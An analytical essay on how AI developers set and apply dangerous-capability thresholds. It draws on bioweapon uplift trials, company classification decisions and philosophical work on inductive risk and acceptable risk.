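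Hong and colleagues describe the average uplift per task as probably modest, and regard their interval as good evidence against an increase of more than about 2.6-fold. That would reassure someone who starts to worry at a fivefold increase, but not someone who starts to worry at a doubling. A cautious reader can add that the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and that developers have since released much stronger models. The researchers say the result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. A sceptical reader can reply that the trial provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, so even someone who completed the sequence might be far from a weapon.

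More trials would settle part of the question of whether AI gives novices meaningful uplift. Suppose a far larger trial with current models established that AI raised completion of the core sequence by a factor of exactly 1.4, from 6.6% to about 9.2%. One person might say that more than nine in ten novices still fail, and that the same help is valuable to students and small laboratories. Another might say that an extra 26 capable people per thousand is far too many when a single one could start an epidemic. They would disagree even though both understood the same evidence. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices.

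### What trials can show

Even the factual part is harder to establish than the usual comparison with drug trials suggests. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the RAND research institute, reports interviews with 16 people who had run AI uplift trials. They described trials in which, unlike in a typical drug trial, the AI being tested changed partway through and people in the control group could start using it by accident.

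Developers update their models while a study is running, so participants may not all receive the same treatment. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants gained access to two newly released models in August 2025, weeks after they had started. Control groups are also difficult to isolate now that many people use AI in everyday work. Four of the 76 people in that trial's control group reported using AI anyway, though excluding them did not change the conclusions.

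Users also change. A trial measures what people can do with AI at their current level of skill, but they may get much better at using it within a year, while the free tools available to everyone improve too. Paskov and colleagues therefore doubt how far a trial's results apply to other people and later dates. Their doubt matters most for the decision developers usually face, about a model nobody has used yet and attackers who would never volunteer for a study.

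The practitioners suggested remedies, including fixed versions of models, shared libraries of tasks and common conventions for baselines. The first two would make trials more accurate. A convention for baselines would make trials easier to compare, but agreeing on a baseline would not show that it was the right one. The study's evidence is limited, since only one of the 16 practitioners worked at an AI company and most had worked on a single trial. Hong also co-wrote the study.

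### Anthropic's 2.8

Anthropic attached a number to uplift in a "bioweapons acquisition uplift trial", reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of criteria. The Institute found no trial of this kind for six other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

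According to *Claude 4*, a set of technical notes on the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic treated an uplift of 2.8 times or less as acceptable. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. The smaller model, Sonnet 4, gave an uplift of 1.70 times.

Opus 4 was therefore under the limit, but Anthropic applied its stricter protections anyway because 2.53 was too close to 2.8. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic's reason, that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". (ASL-3 is the level of protection that Anthropic requires for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain such weapons.) Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional. The decision was defensible, but it depended on a judgement about how close to the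 limit was too close, and that judgement in effect set a lower limit.

To justify choosing 2.8 rather than 2 or 4, a developer would need to estimate how many people might attempt an attack, how often they would succeed without help and how many deaths would follow. It would also have to decide how many expected deaths were too many. Because the trial compared only marks, the developer would then need to work out how marks relate to the chance of success. A plan that earns 25% of the marks may have no chance of working, and neither may one that earns 63% if every stage is essential. But if the extra marks come from the one stage at which everyone used to fail, a 2.53-fold rise in marks could mean a far larger rise in danger.

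### A rule fixed before the results

A more systematic attempt came in July 2026 from researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, wanted a procedure that would decide whether uplift was "material", the word in Amazon's own threshold. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) It has five main steps:

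1. Define a non-expert. In most of the four fields, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject.
2. Define the threat. The scenarios mostly aimed at 100 casualties or more, and the procedure specifies which stages of an attack a plan must cover.
3. Divide the participants into three groups. One group plans with the internet only, and another plans with the model from the start. The remaining group plans without the model on one day and revises its plans with the model on another.
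4. Have experts score the plans for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and chance of success, without knowing who had the model.
5. Compare the scores. Uplift is material if at least one score rises by 10% or more of its scale and the rise is statistically significant at the 5% level. Both must hold for people who planned with the model from the start and for people who used it to revise.

Gupta and colleagues added three further tests. The first required that, in at least 10% of cases, experts rate the model's instruction as equal to that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. The second required more than 70% of the plans made with the model to draw on some technical instruction from it. The researchers chose these thresholds in discussion with experts. The model passed both tests in all four fields, so the results did little to distinguish the fields. The third test compared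 the experts' estimates of success with the success rate of known past attempts at such attacks.

In a trial of the procedure with 527 participants, an unreleased model provided material uplift in one field, radiological weapons. After Amazon trained the model further and updated its content filters, the model no longer exceeded the limits in a new round of tests.

A rule fixed in advance is an improvement on "significant" because the company cannot see an awkward result and then decide that the increase was not material. Another laboratory could also repeat the study and check the verdict. But the company still makes the same judgement earlier, when it chooses the rule's numbers and conditions.

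The requirement that both kinds of planning improve is one example. For chemical weapons, the model improved the practical side of plans that people had already drafted, but not the science. This came near the limit but did not count as material uplift. A company more worried about attackers who already have a plan might have written the rule differently.

Gupta and colleagues also applied the Bonferroni correction, a strict statistical adjustment that reduces false alarms when researchers make many comparisons at once. Vaccaro and colleagues advise against relying on such corrections in safety research because they can hide real dangers, and they think missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. The two teams disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is, and no one could settle that by scoring attack plans.

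The size of the required increase matters even more. This table applies three limits to the same four increases, ignoring statistical significance and treating 10% of a scale as 10 percentage points.

| Increase | At least fivefold (Vaccaro and colleagues' example) | More than 2.8 times (Anthropic, 2025) | At least 10 points (Gupta and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.5% (invented) | Yes | Yes | No |
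| 20% to 28% (invented) | No | No | No |
| 25% to 63% (marks for plans with Opus 4) | No | No | Yes |
| 55.3% to 68.8% (one task in the trial by Hong and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |

The limits are meant for different kinds of score, so the table can't show which model is more dangerous, but it does show how much the verdict depends on the rule. Under the ten-point limit, a model that raised a group's chance of success from zero to 9% would not count as providing material uplift, however terrible the weapon. That model would exceed the fivefold limit, but one that raised the chance from 25% to 100% would not.

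Gupta and colleagues expect that developers will have to recalibrate the limits as models and public tools improve. McDowell's outsider, who doesn't understand what people fear about these weapons, could follow the five steps and reach the same verdict as Amazon if she had the experts' scores. But she could not recalibrate the limits, because she could not work out from the scores whether ten points should become five or fifteen.

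## How much evidence is enough to call a model dangerous

Even if developers agreed on every limit, down to the number of percentage points that make uplift material, someone would still have to decide whether a particular model had crossed one, and the evidence would always leave some doubt. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether anyone can make a decision like this without a value judgement, even on a question as factual as whether a medicine contains poison.

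### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that nobody can. He thought the usual arguments for values in science were weak. Scientists need values to decide which problems to study, but a critic can reply that they do this before the research begins. Scientists also have prejudices, but good ones try to keep them out of their results. Rudner wanted to show that the reasoning itself requires a value judgement:

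1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question.
6. So scientists make ethical judgements as part of their job.

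Rudner took two examples from quality control. We demand strong evidence before accepting that a drug is free of a lethal dose of some toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people, but we accept on weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

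Statisticians make the same kind of choice when they set a significance level. At the usual 5% level, researchers accept a one-in-twenty chance of announcing an effect when none exists. A stricter level would produce fewer false alarms but, unless they collected more data, more missed effects. Rudner quoted a textbook's statement that there is "nothing sacred" about the common levels.

### Report the probability and let others decide

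Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first premise. He agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses but should report how probable they are and leave the decision to the people who will act on them.

Jeffrey imagined a scientist testing whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey and not for the child. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, her verdict will be wrong for either the doctor or the vet. Applying the stricter standard to both doesn't help, because the vet would then discard vaccine that was good enough for the monkey. If she instead tells them how probable it is that the batch is free of live virus, each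 can make a sensible decision.

The probability that a model can build working attacks on a popular browser matters to the company deciding whether to release the model, to a hospital deciding whether to replace its old computers this month, and to an insurer setting premiums. Each would lose something different by being wrong, so no single verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" will suit them all.

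Rudner had already answered the suggestion that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to assign probabilities to hypotheses, and that physics textbooks do not give a probability for each law.

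Jeffrey's reply is consistent, since a person can be 30% confident of something without separately judging her own confidence. But a company that publishes such a figure has to decide when to stop testing, and it would be reasonable to test for longer if an error could kill people.

### Where to set the bar

The people who receive the probability then need a rule for acting on it. Jeffrey used the standard rule, which is to choose the option with the best expected result. Suppose a company must decide whether to classify a model as dangerous. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, F the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a miss. The loss from a correct decision is zero.

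| | The model has the capability | The model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Classify it as dangerous | 0 | F |
| Do not classify it | M | 0 |

Classifying the model has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if the model lacks the capability. Not classifying it has an expected cost of p × M. The company should therefore classify the model when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, so the rule is to classify when

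p > F / (F + M)

The probability threshold for calling a model dangerous is the harm from a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms from a false alarm and a missed danger. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so nobody has to put a price on an epidemic, but someone does have to say roughly how many false alarms would be as bad as an epidemic.

Suppose two evaluators have read the same logs and agree there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous. One runs security for a group of hospitals and thinks a miss would be nine times as bad as a false alarm. The other maintains open-source software, relies on models like this one to find flaws in it, and thinks a false alarm would be four times as bad as a miss.

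| | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Bar | Verdict at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital security chief | 1 | 9 | 10% | Dangerous |
| Software maintainer | 4 | 1 | 80% | Not dangerous |

Two evaluators can agree on every fact about a model, including the probability that it is dangerous, and still disagree about whether to call it dangerous, without either making an error of reasoning. If one requires a probability of at least 10% and the other at least 80%, they will disagree when the probability falls between those thresholds and agree when it is below 10% or above 80%.

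The rule needs a probability, and for a new kind of model people may have no good grounds for choosing one. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed minimax, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Jeffrey thought this too pessimistic as a general policy, though sensible in some conditions. Minimax still requires a value judgement. If the evaluators had no test results and compared only their worst outcomes, the security chief would classify every model as dangerous and the maintainer would classify none as dangerous.

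### Values in the data

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists face the same problem long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a study published in 1978, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then examined their organs. Regulators relied heavily on the slides of the female rats' livers. Pathologists reread these slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and the three readings produced different tumour counts. The seven pathologists who did the last reading could not readily agree, so they settled cases by majority vote.

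A pathologist who counts doubtful growths as cancer makes dioxin look more harmful and may burden industry with needless rules, while one who counts them as harmless may leave the public exposed. Hiding each rat's dose would normally stop her from favouring one result. But the pathologists could recognize livers from the two highest-dose groups, where most of the doubtful cases were, by other signs of poisoning.

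The scientists also had to interpret the finding that rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in cancer. Small doses might be safe, or the study might have been too small, since a study with 50 rats per group cannot detect one extra cancer per hundred rats. Countries that assumed a safe dose exists allowed roughly 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

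People who test AI models face similar choices. Suppose a model's attack on a browser works only after the tester restarts the computer. Someone has to decide whether that counts as a success, and the cautious answer depends on whether she worries more about missing a danger or raising a false alarm. Testing with too few attempts can also miss a danger. If a model fails in all of 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be nearly 3% by the usual 95% standard, and an attacker who made a thousand attempts at that rate could expect almost 30 successes.

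In Douglas's account, values have only an indirect role. They help scientists decide how much risk of each kind of error to accept when the evidence leaves room for error, but wanting a chemical to be safe is no evidence that it is. She thinks values matter little when the evidence is overwhelming, or when an error would have no effect outside the research.

Jeffrey could answer that scientists should publish their slides so that others can read them differently, as happened with the dioxin study. That would be harder for tests involving weapons, because, as Paskov and colleagues note, published uplift studies often leave out important details of their methods for safety reasons. Outsiders who receive only the final figure cannot rework it using different choices.

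### Betz's hedged reports

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) is the most careful defence of value-free science against this argument. The philosopher Gregor Betz wants scientists to keep moral and political values out of their findings because he thinks that in a democracy legitimate institutions, not a handful of experts, should set collective goals. He accepts that Rudner's and Douglas's argument succeeds if scientists must give plain answers such as "dioxins cause cancer", but he thinks they can give hedged ones. They can report a range instead of a single figure, repeat the analysis with different models and significance levels, or say what follows if the reader accepts a certain chance of error.

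Unlike Jeffrey, Betz holds that such reports need not contain probabilities. He points to the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors. It distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to one whose full probability distribution scientists can estimate, and recommends a different kind of statement for each. If scientists know only that a quantity will rise, they should say that without guessing by how much.

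Douglas anticipated this reply in a 2009 book, arguing that even a statement of uncertainty may be wrong, and that judging it accurate enough is a moral judgement. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as "plutonium is toxic", and in the extreme case can say that they do not know. He grants that such claims might still be false, but thinks decision-makers needn't worry about that kind of doubt.

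Betz is right that a hedged report is often possible, and it can be useful. For example, an AI developer might report a 20% to 40% chance that a model has some capability. By the rule above, anyone who thinks a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm should classify the model as dangerous, and anyone who thinks it is less than one and a half times as bad should not. People between those ratios can see that the evidence doesn't settle the question for them.

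His critics doubt that hedging removes the problem. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to him, argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" claims and so does not escape Rudner's argument. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, but makes a broader assumption than Rudner about the form in which they must report their results.

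Hedging also depends on someone else making the decision. A government can read a climate report and then choose a policy. Under the frontier safety frameworks, the company that estimates the danger usually also decides whether its model has crossed the threshold. Even if its evaluators write a perfectly hedged report, its executives still have to decide yes or no.

### "Cannot rule out"

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI called the decision precautionary and acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for that level. Fortune (2025) quoted a public post in which Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that releasing the model without extensive protections would have been "deeply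 irresponsible", though the company could not say for sure that the model was dangerous. The protections included refusing requests that might be meant to help someone produce a bioweapon and sending suspicious ones to experts for review. OpenAI used almost identical wording to classify its GPT-5 reasoning model soon afterwards.

In these cases, OpenAI chose to place the burden of proof on the claim that the model was below the threshold, so uncertainty led to more protection. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organization that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, praised the decision about ChatGPT agent as a good practice for other developers. NTI's *Risky Business* described such precaution as essential with emerging technologies. Favoring precaution is a judgement about which mistake is worse, and someone who had wanted the model for vaccine research might have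 judged differently.

In February 2026 OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as its first "High" model in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It had described an earlier coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, as very capable in cybersecurity but below "High".

No evidence makes a hypothesis certainly false, so "cannot rule out" literally applies to almost any capable model. A company that places GPT-5.2-Codex below the threshold and GPT-5.3-Codex above it as a precaution must be treating some remaining chance of danger as too small to matter. If it considers a danger ruled out once the probability drops below 5%, then by the classification rule it is acting as if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A company that waited for definitive evidence, and took that to mean a 95% probability, would be acting as if a false alarm were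 19 times as bad as a miss.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the label triggers. For GPT-5.3-Codex, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect very little of its traffic. If that is right, a mistaken "High" rating inconveniences some programmers and security researchers, and a low bar for evidence is easy to defend. An open-weight developer cannot reroute requests on other people's computers. If its only effective safeguard is to withhold the model, a false alarm means that it and its users lose the whole release, but missing a real danger may also be worse because nobody can recall the weights.

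False alarms also have greater consequences at OpenAI's "Critical" level, which requires safeguards during development. In August 2026 OpenAI nevertheless said that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. Again the company put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe. The August statement was a precaution under uncertainty, whereas the Critical classification in September was a claim about what Astra could do.

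Anthropic had reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when it applied stricter protections because it could not clearly rule out the danger. It later put Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 (help with known chemical and biological weapons) but not at CB-2 (help with new ones). The company set the burden of proof here too, but for CB-2 it is less obvious which claim had to be proved. "Not CB-2" could mean that Anthropic thought the capability very unlikely, which would put the burden on the claim of safety, or only that the evidence for it fell short, which would put the burden on the claim of danger.

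Under the classification rule, the bar for CB-2 depends on the harm done by both misses and false alarms. New weapons could be worse, which would make a miss more harmful and lower the bar. But if the CB-2 safeguards would also shut out more legitimate medical research, false alarms would do more harm and the bar would rise. Two companies with identical test results and definitions could put Opus 5 at different levels because they weighed these harms differently.

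In all these cases, the company chose how much evidence to require. A false alarm would lose it customers, while most of the harm from a missed danger would fall on other people, so it has a reason to require too much. The precautionary ratings are some evidence that OpenAI resisted this temptation, though weaker evidence where the extra safeguards placed little burden on the company.

### Why the argument needs no thick concept

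Rudner's argument does not depend on the word "dangerous". The hypothesis that a model can build a working attack on the current version of Chrome in at least one attempt out of twenty neither praises nor condemns the model, and McDowell's outsider could understand it perfectly. Evaluators who accept it on limited evidence still risk being wrong, and they have to decide how much of that risk to take. The same was true of Rudner's drug and belt buckles, and of the mushroom that might be edible.

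So even if Elstein and Hurka are right that people can separate the descriptive part of a thick concept from the evaluative part, values still affect whether anyone should accept that the descriptive part is true. Betz distinguishes two objections to value-free science for this reason. The first is that some words mix facts and values, and he cites Putnam as an example. The second is that scientists must weigh the consequences of error. He offers his hedged reports as an answer only to the second.

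Hedging would not do much to resolve disagreement about what a term means. "There is a 30% chance that this model gives novices meaningful uplift" is a properly hedged statement, but readers who disagree about how much uplift is meaningful will take it to predict different things. They need to agree on a definition before the probability can help them. Even with a precise definition, they would still have to decide how sure they need to be that a model meets it.

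More evidence also affects the two problems differently. The hospital security chief and the software maintainer would agree about a model once tests made the capability nearly certain or very unlikely, even if their values stayed the same. People who disagree about whether a 1.4-fold uplift is meaningful can still disagree when they know the figure exactly. But developers have to classify a model before they have evidence that strong. The uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants, fewer than the trial by Hong and colleagues, which was also too small to settle the question.

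## "Acceptable risk"

An acceptable risk is a level of risk that a decision-maker judges permissible, given the benefits and the alternatives. Before scientists could measure the risk and leave rule-makers to judge whether it is acceptable, they would need to know what "risk" means. The Society for Risk Analysis once appointed a committee to define the word. *Reverse-Engineering Risk* (O'Sullivan and Mace, 2024) quotes a speaker who recalled that the committee gave up after four years and suggested that authors each choose their own definition and explain it clearly.

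### Five senses of "risk"

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists the commonest technical meanings and illustrates them with smoking.

| "Risk" can mean | Example |
|---|---|
| An unwanted event that may or may not occur | Lung cancer is a major risk for smokers |
| The cause of such an event | Smoking is the biggest health risk in industrialized countries |
| The probability of such an event | The risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life is as high as 50% |
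| The statistically expected value of such events | The total risk from smoking is higher than from any other cause that analysts have studied |
| The fact that someone decides with known probabilities | Whether to smoke is a "decision under risk" |

Engineers usually use "risk" to mean either the probability of a harmful event or its expected value, which is the probability multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be, often the number of people it would kill. A 1% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people has an expected value of 10 deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces the expected-value sense to an American study of reactor safety in 1975. This is now the standard technical meaning in many fields, though it has had almost no effect on how other people use the word.

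Expected values let analysts compare very different dangers, but a hazard that is certain to kill 10 people has the same expected death toll as a 1% chance of killing 1,000. An analyst who ranks the two as equal risks has made a value judgment that a rare disaster is no worse than a smaller, certain loss. This matters for AI because companies' safety frameworks mostly address rare disasters.

Hansson also points out that people rarely know probabilities exactly, except for things like dice and coins. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of an accident at one in a million, and a resident thinks there is a 1% chance that they have overlooked something that makes it one in a thousand. Her estimate is then about 11 in a million, and most of it comes from the possibility that the experts are wrong. Hansson thinks it can be rational to doubt an expert's figure for this reason.

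### Is risk a thick concept?

Philosophers disagree about whether the size of a risk depends on how probable an event is, how easily it could happen, or how much explanation it would need if it did. But as O'Sullivan and Mace describe them, all three of these leading accounts define a risk in terms of a "disvaluable" event, which fits the fact that people don't normally speak of the risk of winning a lottery.

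Niklas Möller argues that risk and safety are both thick concepts. Analysts often define risk as a combination of probability and harm. Harm is evaluative, because calling an effect a harm means saying that it is bad for someone, though analysts often treat both probability and harm as matters for science. A tattoo and a burn both damage the skin, yet people usually count only the burn as a harm.

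The obvious reply is that analysts can count deaths without evaluating them. A clerk who didn't care about the victims would get the same total from the death certificates as a grieving relative. If a rule defines risk as the expected number of deaths, then "risk" is no more a thick concept than "flammable" is. Someone who disliked the negative tone of "risk" could say "chance" without changing the figure.

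This reply works against the argument from harm, at least for rules that mention only deaths. But Möller (2009), in *Thick Concepts in Practice*, gives three further reasons why no neutral measure can replace the concept of risk:

- **Uncertainty about the estimate.** Two medicines might each have an estimated death rate of one in 100,000, one based on twenty years of records and the other on a small trial. Most people would call the well-studied one safer.
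- **The distribution of harm.** Ten expected deaths spread across a country may seem a different risk from ten expected deaths in one village.
- **The borders of the risk.** Someone has to decide what belongs to a risk at all, for example whether the risk from a dam includes sabotage.

An analyst could respond by reporting more numbers, such as a range for each medicine and a separate figure for the village, and still be describing facts. But she could not measure how much a wide range or a concentrated harm should count when she says which option is riskier overall. So Möller's argument is strongest against a single ranking of risks and much weaker against the individual figures behind it.

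Möller concludes that the descriptive and evaluative sides of a thick concept form a whole, and he criticizes analyses that simply add an evaluation to a factual description. Like Putnam's argument about "cruel", his argument does not rule out the kind of separability that Elstein and Hurka defend, in which an evaluation helps determine what the word applies to.

### Deaths per ton and deaths per miner

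Deaths are the easiest harm to count, but counting them does not always settle whether a risk has grown. The psychologist Paul Slovic, who studies how people judge risks, retells an example from Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in American coal mines fell sharply per ton of coal but rose slightly per miner. Both trends were possible because each miner was producing much more coal.

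| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Miners | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Coal produced | 500 million tons | 500 million tons |
| Accidental deaths in a year | 200 | 110 |
| Deaths per million tons | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Deaths per thousand miners | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Coal mines became safer measured by deaths per ton of coal but more dangerous measured by deaths per miner. Slovic observes that someone thinking of a nation that needs a fixed amount of coal might prefer the first measure, while a union leader might prefer the second.

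Both sides of the argument about thickness can use the example. A defender of the neutral view can say that anyone can calculate either rate without approving or disapproving of anything, so "mining became riskier" is merely incomplete, and the dispute ends once people name the measure. Möller's side can answer that people who ask whether mining has become riskier usually want to know whether to worry or act, and for that they need to know which measure matters. I think the example clearly shows that values affect the choice of what to count. It gives less support to the stronger claim that values are part of the meaning of "risk".

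Slovic (1999) concludes in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that defining risk is an exercise of power, because whoever defines it influences which option will look safest or most sensible. He writes that "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed".

AI developers could exercise this power without stating anything false. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer halves the rate at which its model helps with fraud, from 10 to 5 cases per million requests, while its traffic grows from 100 million to 400 million requests a month. The developer can truthfully report that the risk per request has halved, but the police would probably care more that the number of frauds has doubled, from 1,000 to 2,000 a month.

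In *The Laws of Fear*, a review essay replying to Slovic, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) argues that people make many mistakes about risk, so sensible law will follow statistical evidence rather than ordinary people's judgements. This is good advice when a vivid accident has frightened people into ignoring a larger danger. It doesn't help us choose between deaths per ton and deaths per miner as the measure of risk in coal mines, because both are statistical evidence.

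### What "acceptable" adds

Unlike "risk", "acceptable" is almost thin. Calling a risk acceptable means that someone may run it, but conveys very little about what the risk is like. Equal risks can also differ in how acceptable they are. O'Sullivan and Mace describe a thought experiment by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard about two hidden bombs, each with odds of fourteen million to one against exploding. One explodes if certain lottery numbers come up, and the other only after a series of absurd events, including the King of England spontaneously speaking Polish in a speech. In a later survey, people tended to rate the bombs as equally risky but said they would rather face the second one.

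People who call a risk acceptable also have to say who is accepting it. Risk-bearing capacity is an established technique for estimating how much risk an organization can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. A company could use it to find out which risks are acceptable to itself, but an accident that the company would easily survive could badly harm people outside it.

Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the alternatives. Most patients would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in an operation if the disease would otherwise kill one in ten, but hardly any would if a tablet worked equally well. European transport regulators use a similar comparison when they require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing one.

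AI companies sometimes judge the risk of their models relative to what competitors release. Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. Someone who instead compares the risk with that of a world in which neither company releases such a model could reject this reasoning without disputing any of the facts.

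Consent can affect whether a risk is acceptable, even when the probability and the harm are the same. A patient who signs a consent form before an operation has agreed to the risk, whereas a family living beside a chemical plant may never have had a choice. Most people whom an AI-assisted attack might harm are like the family, since they did not agree to the model's release and may never have used it.

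Some victims cannot even find out what harmed them. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to 5 of the 1,000 people exposed to it:

- The first causes a liver cancer that almost nobody else gets, so doctors can identify the victims.
- The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%. Statisticians can detect the increase, but nobody can say which patients the chemical made ill.
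- The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%, which nobody can distinguish from chance.

Hansson notes that societies spend much more to save people they can identify than to prevent the same number of anonymous deaths, and he finds this hard to justify. He also rejects the view that an effect too small to detect need not concern anyone. An AI model that slightly increased ordinary online fraud could resemble the third chemical, because its victims could not consent beforehand or complain afterwards.

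### Assessing risk and managing it

American regulators tried to keep questions like these apart from the science. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book, divides the work into two stages. In risk assessment, scientists estimate the danger of a substance by asking whether it causes harm, how the harm varies with dose, and how much of it people are exposed to. In risk management, officials decide what to do about the danger, considering costs, laws and public concerns.

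Congress had asked for the study to strengthen the "reliability and objectivity" of the science behind health regulation, after disputes over substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde insulation. The division is meant to stop officials who want to approve a chemical from pressing scientists for a lower risk estimate, and to stop scientists from settling a policy question by presenting their preference as a measurement. The committee did not recommend radical changes to the agencies that assessed risks, because it thought the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganization would not fix.

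The division became the standard model, and the National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) still described current practice in its terms. But critics think value judgements enter the scientific side when data is incomplete. Scientists who have results only for rats on high doses must make assumptions about people on low ones. The amount of dioxin that countries allowed, for example, depended largely on whether they assumed that a safe dose exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports frequent complaints that "hidden" values in risk assessments lead people to accept too much risk.

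Möller argues that the public need not always follow the recommendations of the experts who know most about a risk, and he applies this to risk assessment as well as risk management. Slovic, who sat on the 1983 committee, later wanted more public participation in both.

These critics are right that the line does not separate facts from values. It may still be worth keeping, because it makes it harder for people to start from the decision they want and adjust the estimate until it fits. A sales director who wants to launch a pesticide should not decide which doubtful growths count as tumours, even if the pathologist who does decide has to use some judgement. At an AI company, the same executives may oversee both the tests and the release.

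### Capability thresholds in place of risk limits

Some industries state the risk they accept as a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour, or about one failure in 114,000 years of continuous flight. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable".

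Numerical limits do not remove the need for judgement. Safety standards commonly require operators to reduce risks that fall between two such limits until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", and people can disagree about what is reasonable. But critics can see the limits and argue that they are too high. In aviation, the regulator sets the limit and companies have to meet it.

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability is only a proxy for risk. A capability shows that harm is possible, but its likelihood also depends on things outside the model, such as how many attackers there are and what they want.

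When a company decides its safeguards are good enough to release a model that has crossed a capability threshold, it still accepts whatever risk remains. Readers cannot tell how much risk that is, and perhaps the company can't either.

Ziosi and colleagues also found that company frameworks usually judge each kind of risk separately and include little about the total. Suppose a developer accepts a 1% chance of disaster from each of four independent dangers. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. A company might consider 1% acceptable and 3.9% unacceptable, but a framework that covers only one danger at a time would not require it to judge the total.

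### The European Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further than most company frameworks because it asks signatories to set explicit criteria for accepting risk and to apply them with a safety margin. The margin must account for improvements to the model after testing, capabilities that the tests missed, and safeguards that users might get round.

Engineers design bridges to carry two or three times the heaviest load they expect. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers often leave out such a safety margin. A company that includes one still has to decide how large to make it, which depends on how bad it thinks a missed danger would be compared with a false alarm.

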